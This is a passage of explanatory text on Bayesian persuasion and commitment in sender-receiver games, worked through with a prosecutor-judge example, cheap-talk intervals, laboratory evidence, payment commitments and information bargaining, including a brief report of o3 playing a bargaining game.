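The announcements in the previous section were about what the speaker would do. A message can also be about a fact the speaker knows and the listener doesn't, such as whether a product works. Economists call the speaker the *sender*, the listener the *receiver* and the unknown fact the *state*. The sender can choose a message after learning the state, or it can fix a *reporting rule* beforehand, which gives the probability of each message in each state. A reporting rule is a kind of policy, and a sender who visibly commits to one is a leader.

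### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty.

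Before learning anything about the case, the prosecutor designs an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows both the design and the result:

```
   [reporting rule] ------------> [judge]
          |                      ^       \
          v                     /         v
      (report) ----------------       <payoffs of both players>
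          ^                               ^
          |                              /
       (guilt) --------------------------
```

If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because the 30 percent chance of guilt is below the one half she requires to convict. If it reveals everything, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that sometimes implicates innocent defendants.

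Suppose there are 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, and the report is "guilty" for all the guilty and for a share *x* of the innocent. The judge sees 30 + 70*x* reports of "guilty", of which 30 are true. She convicts if at least half are true, which requires 70*x* to be at most 30. The prosecutor therefore sets *x* to 3/7, and the judge convicts 60 people. No reporting rule can produce more convictions, because at least half of those she convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

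| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals everything | 30% | 100% |
| Reports "guilty" for all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | 60% | 70% |

The judge knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to maximise convictions. But the report is no use to her, since she would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone. As with the best randomised policy in the running game, the leader (here the prosecutor) makes the follower (the judge) indifferent between her options. If he wants her to strictly prefer conviction, he can have the report accuse 29 innocent people instead of 30 and still get 59 convictions.

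Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems in general by looking at the receiver's beliefs. A reporting rule splits the initial belief into several possible beliefs, whose average must equal the initial one. Here the judge ends up certain of innocence 40 percent of the time and gives guilt a probability of one half the other 60 percent, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the initial belief. Any split with the right average is possible, so the sender picks the one with the highest average payoff. The sender should therefore reveal everything if their payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief, and nothing if it is concave.

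### If the sender can change the report

Suppose the prosecutor announces the 3/7 rule but can rewrite the report after seeing the facts. Under the rule, he should report "innocent" in 40 cases out of 100, and the judge then acquits. He would get a conviction by writing "guilty" instead, so he always writes "guilty". The judge therefore learns nothing from the report and acquits everyone.

No other set of messages helps the prosecutor. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so he sends only the messages most likely to produce one. Averaged over these messages, the probability of guilt is still 30 percent. After at least one of them, the judge must therefore think the probability of guilt is below one half, so she acquits. Since all the messages he uses are equally likely to bring a conviction, none of them does.

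The prosecutor's 60 percent conviction rate depends on something that stops him from falsifying the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 ruling in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Their other examples include schools that fix a coarse grading scale and medical researchers who must register a trial before they enrol any patients.

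The prosecutor doesn't have to commit to reporting every result. He may withhold results, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and he can't misstate what it found. She then treats silence as bad news for his case, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the possible outcomes are the same as when he must report everything. He also doesn't want to investigate further. After a report of "guilty" the judge already convicts, so more facts could only lose him the conviction, and after "innocent" she is certain of the defendant's innocence, so more facts wouldn't change her mind. But he needs control over what evidence exists. If an unexpected witness comes forward, *Brady* may require him to report testimony he would never have sought.

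### What uncommitted messages can convey

The prosecutor's word is worthless because he wants the same verdict in every case. When interests partly agree, a sender who has committed to nothing can still convey something. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later corrected the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

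In the usual example, an adviser knows the right budget, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to set exactly that budget, while the adviser wants it to be 1/20 higher. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the budget chosen and the one they want. If the receiver believed exact figures, the adviser would add 1/20 to each one. If the adviser instead reports only which interval the figure falls in, the only way to exaggerate is to claim a higher interval, which may raise the budget by more than the adviser wants.

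At the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two budgets the receiver would set, so the adviser's ideal budget there lies halfway between them. Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 1/5. Three intervals fit, with lengths 2/15, 1/3 and 8/15. Four would need a total length of more than 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5, so at most three distinct messages are possible.

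Both the adviser and the receiver would gain if the adviser could commit to reporting the truth. With three messages, the adviser's expected loss is about 0.018 and the receiver's is about 0.016. Full disclosure would reduce these losses to 0.0025 and 0. The adviser would use commitment to make truthful reports credible, whereas the prosecutor uses it to mislead the judge as often as the judge will tolerate.

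### Rules that bind only some of the time

A sender may be able to revise a report only some of the time. Suppose the prosecutor's announced rule determines the report with probability *ρ*, and otherwise he can write what he likes. The judge can't tell which has happened. Even if the announced rule is truthful, an innocent defendant is reported as guilty with probability 1 − *ρ*, because the prosecutor reports guilt whenever he is free to choose. The judge will convict on a guilty report only if this probability is at most 3/7, so *ρ* must be at least 4/7.

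If the rule binds more than 4/7 of the time, the prosecutor loses nothing. When it binds 80 percent of the time, for example, he announces that he will accuse only 2/7 of the innocent. His later revisions raise that share to 3/7, and he still gets convictions in 60 percent of cases. If the rule binds less than 4/7 of the time, he gets no convictions. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the same kind of partial credibility, using a central bank that usually publishes its official report but sometimes releases whatever message a political leader prefers.

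Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested such rules on 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Each round went as follows:

1. The sender publicly announced how likely each message ("red", "blue" or a blank) would be for each colour.
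2. The sender saw the ball and could secretly change the rule for that colour. (Senders whose rule always bound them skipped this step.)
3. The receiver guessed, knowing the announced rule and the message, but not whether the message came from the announced rule or the revised one.

The announced rule bound the sender 20, 80 or 100 percent of the time. Senders could lie in half the sessions, while in the other half they could leave the message blank but not name the wrong colour.

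Commitment should have opposite effects in the two halves. Senders need it to be believed when they can lie, and to keep information hidden when they can conceal but not lie. In the second case, without commitment, a sender who sees a red ball says so, and receivers conclude that a blank message means blue. A committed sender can instead send a blank for every red ball and half the blue ones, which makes red a reasonable guess after a blank.

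The table shows how much information senders gave, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an ideal receiver who draws the right conclusion from each message. A correlation of 0 means no information and 1 means full information. The results come from the last ten of 25 rounds.

| How often the rule binds | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed | Can only conceal: predicted | Can only conceal: observed |
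|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both columns of results change in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. The senders' revisions also fit the theory. When the rule bound 80 percent of the time and senders could lie, their announced rules scored 0.43 and their revised ones 0.02. When they could only conceal, the announced rules scored 0.83 and the revised ones 0.99. Receivers took this into account and gave much more weight to an announced rule that always bound the sender than to one that bound only 20 percent of the time.

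In theory, a fully committed sender should give the same amount of information whether or not lying is possible, but the scores in the bottom row were 0.34 when senders could lie and 0.77 when they couldn't. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders announce the rule they would follow if they could not commit. They reveal too little when they can lie and too much when they can't. A model that includes these senders reproduces a considerable part of the gap. Banning false statements may therefore make senders more informative in practice, even where theory predicts no effect.

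Real receivers' behavior can't directly explain the gap, because the scores use an ideal receiver's guesses. But it did affect which rules worked well. Real receivers didn't switch sharply from blue to red at a probability of one half, so a sender did better by truthfully identifying more than half the blue balls. Similarly, Muthukumar and Sahai's leaders did better by keeping some distance from the point where the follower changes its reply.

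### Promising to pay

A shopkeeper who can't commit to honest advice can still offer a refund if the product is defective. Geffner (2026) studies such promises in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*. Before anyone knows the state, players commit to payments that depend on the state and the receiver's action. They can promise to pay the other player or to "burn" money, which goes to nobody. The sender then learns the state and sends an uncommitted message, and the receiver acts. The state becomes known afterwards, so the promises are enforceable.

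Geffner compares five arrangements: only the sender commits, only the receiver commits, both commit at once, the sender commits first, or the receiver commits first. One of his examples has two equally likely states, with the sender's payoff listed first:

| | Receiver plays A | Receiver plays B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| State 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

The sender always wants A, so its messages carry no information. The receiver expects 2 from A and 1 from B, so it always plays A. Their expected payoffs add up to 6, the most they can get together.

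If both commit at the same time, they can end up with less. Suppose the sender promises to burn 5, and the receiver 12, if the receiver plays A in state 2. Both then want B in state 2, so the sender truthfully recommends A in state 1 and B in state 2. The sender expects 2 and the receiver 3, a total of 5, and nobody burns anything.

Neither player can do better by changing its promises alone if any change makes the receiver ignore the sender's advice. Without useful advice, the receiver would avoid A because of its own promise, so a sender who withdrew its promise would get 0. Paying the receiver enough to choose A anyway would cost the sender more than the 4 it would gain. A receiver who withdrew its promise would go back to always playing A and get 2 instead of 3.

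In a second example, the players want opposite actions in each of two equally likely states. The sender gets 3 when its preferred action is played, the receiver gets 2 when its own is, and each gets nothing otherwise. Without promises they expect 2.5 in total, but they would get 3 if the receiver always took the sender's preferred action. The table gives the possible equilibrium totals after any burning, calculated from Geffner's general formulas where he doesn't work out the case himself.

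| Order of promises | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| No promises | 6 | 2.5 |
| Both at once | From 5 or less up to 6 | At most 2.5 |
| Sender first | 6 | 2.5 |
| Receiver first | 2 to 6 | 2.5 to 3 |

These examples reflect general results. If the sender commits first, the players' total payoff is never lower than the best they could get if the same action were taken in every state, but they may be unable to do better. If the receiver commits first, there is always an equilibrium with the highest possible total, but there may also be very bad ones. If both commit at the same time, neither that minimum nor an equilibrium with the highest total is guaranteed.

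The sender can protect the total by promising to burn money in amounts that make it rank the actions the same way in every state. Its advice is then uninformative, and it pays the receiver just enough to choose the best single action. A receiver who goes first can promise large penalties that make uninformative advice unattractive to the sender. If the receiver promises something else, the sender can respond with uninformative advice, which removes any gain from the change.

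When only the sender can commit, the total has the same lower limit as when the sender goes first. If only the receiver commits, it may gain in a good equilibrium, but it can't guarantee itself more than it would get by ignoring all messages.

Payments can also replace a commitment to a reporting rule. Suppose the prosecutor publicly arranges a lottery whose result only he will see. With probability 4/7, he must burn 2 whenever the judge convicts an innocent person, and otherwise he faces no penalty. In the equilibrium where the judge acts on his reports, he reports innocent defendants truthfully 4/7 of the time and calls them guilty the rest of the time, as under the best reporting rule. He wins convictions in 60 percent of cases and never pays the penalty.

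Geffner proves that private lotteries over burning always let the sender do as well as the best reporting rule, but no better. The result of the draw must stay secret because, if the judge could see it, she would convict the guilty when the penalty applied and nobody when it didn't, for an average conviction rate of about 17 percent.

### When the receiver can commit too

In the prosecutor's example, only the prosecutor can commit. If the judge instead moves first and commits to acquitting everyone unless the investigation reveals everything, the prosecutor can win convictions in either 30 percent of cases or none. He therefore reveals everything, and the judge is always right. His conviction rate falls from 60 percent to 30 percent because he moves second, even though he has the same access to the facts as before.

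Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that earlier researchers confused these two advantages, knowing more and proposing first. In a long relationship, the receiver can also commit to a rule for acting on reports, and the two sides can bargain over both rules before they use them. If they fail to agree, the receiver ignores the sender. Under the rule the prosecutor likes best, the judge loses nothing by ignoring him, since she is right 70 percent of the time either way. If he offered to accuse only 2/7 of the innocent defendants, she would be right 80 percent of the time by listening. Ignoring him would then make her right less often, so she would need a real commitment to make the threat credible.

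Lin and colleagues tested the idea with language models told to act as rational, self-interested players. In the main version, the proposer could get at most 2/3, and an equal split gave each side 1/3. When OpenAI's o3 model played both sides and the same side always proposed, the proposer averaged 0.66 over 12 runs. When the sides took turns, the average fell to 0.49. In an equivalent bargaining game without any reports, the averages were 0.67 and 0.40. Taking turns removed about half of the proposer's advantage in the reporting game, and more of it in plain bargaining. The researchers selected the models because they could reproduce known solutions, so these results are better evidence about what the theory implies than about how people would bargain.
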